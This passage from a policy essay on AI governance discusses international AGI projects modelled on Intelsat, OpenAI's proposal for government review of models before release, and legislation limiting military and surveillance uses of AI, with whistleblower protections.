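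Allied governments would add overseers whom an American president could not dismiss. They would also have a strong interest in joining, because after a sudden enough leap in AI, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explores this possibility. But a partnership that absorbed every other project would still be a monopoly. Washington could also cut off its partners, as it cut off foreign users in June 2026, unless they held working copies of the models. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if better methods greatly reduced the need for chips.

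Researchers at Forethought have discussed Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for an international AGI project. Its members voted according to how much they invested, and the United States started with about 61 per cent of the vote. A similar arrangement would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. The United States might accept it because it would start with a majority, but allies might object for the same reason. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project.

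A narrower option is to centralise only the most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. Many companies would then adapt and sell the resulting models. This would stop American companies from racing to train larger models while keeping some competition among sellers. It would work only if the central body stayed out of everything else, which would be hard to guarantee once it controlled the world's best model.

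OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would leave the final decision on each release to the developer, although OpenAI says democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on reviewing models. Developers would have to submit the most capable models for government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model if the evaluators missed their deadline. Federal agencies could not use unevaluated frontier systems. The plan would protect companies from arbitrary officials but do little about a developer that ignores a warning.

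### Writing limits on military use into law

Congress could also settle the questions that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can rewrite the directive and only has to tell Congress about the changes. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a bipartisan House task force on AI recommended "robust oversight" of these policies, with the Armed Services Committee leading hearings, which can expose a bad policy but can't forbid it.

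Congress came closer to setting a binding limit on surveillance. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data from brokers without a court order, but the Senate never passed the bill. It would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern about lawful surveillance.

Limiting military uses of AI by law has large advantages over limiting them in a developer's contract. A law would apply to every supplier, and to models with published weights that the military runs itself. No developer would lose a contract by insisting on the limits, because its rivals would face the same ones. The Pentagon could keep its "any lawful use" clause, since the disputed uses would be unlawful. Elected representatives would have set the limits, which answers the complaint that Anthropic was claiming a private veto.

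A law on military AI would be hard to enforce. In 1978 Congress required the government to get court orders for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without court orders, and the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* published the story in December 2005. A law on military AI would therefore need to let someone outside the chain of command inspect the records of classified systems, and to protect employees who report a breach. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove with AI. She suggests also protecting those who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.
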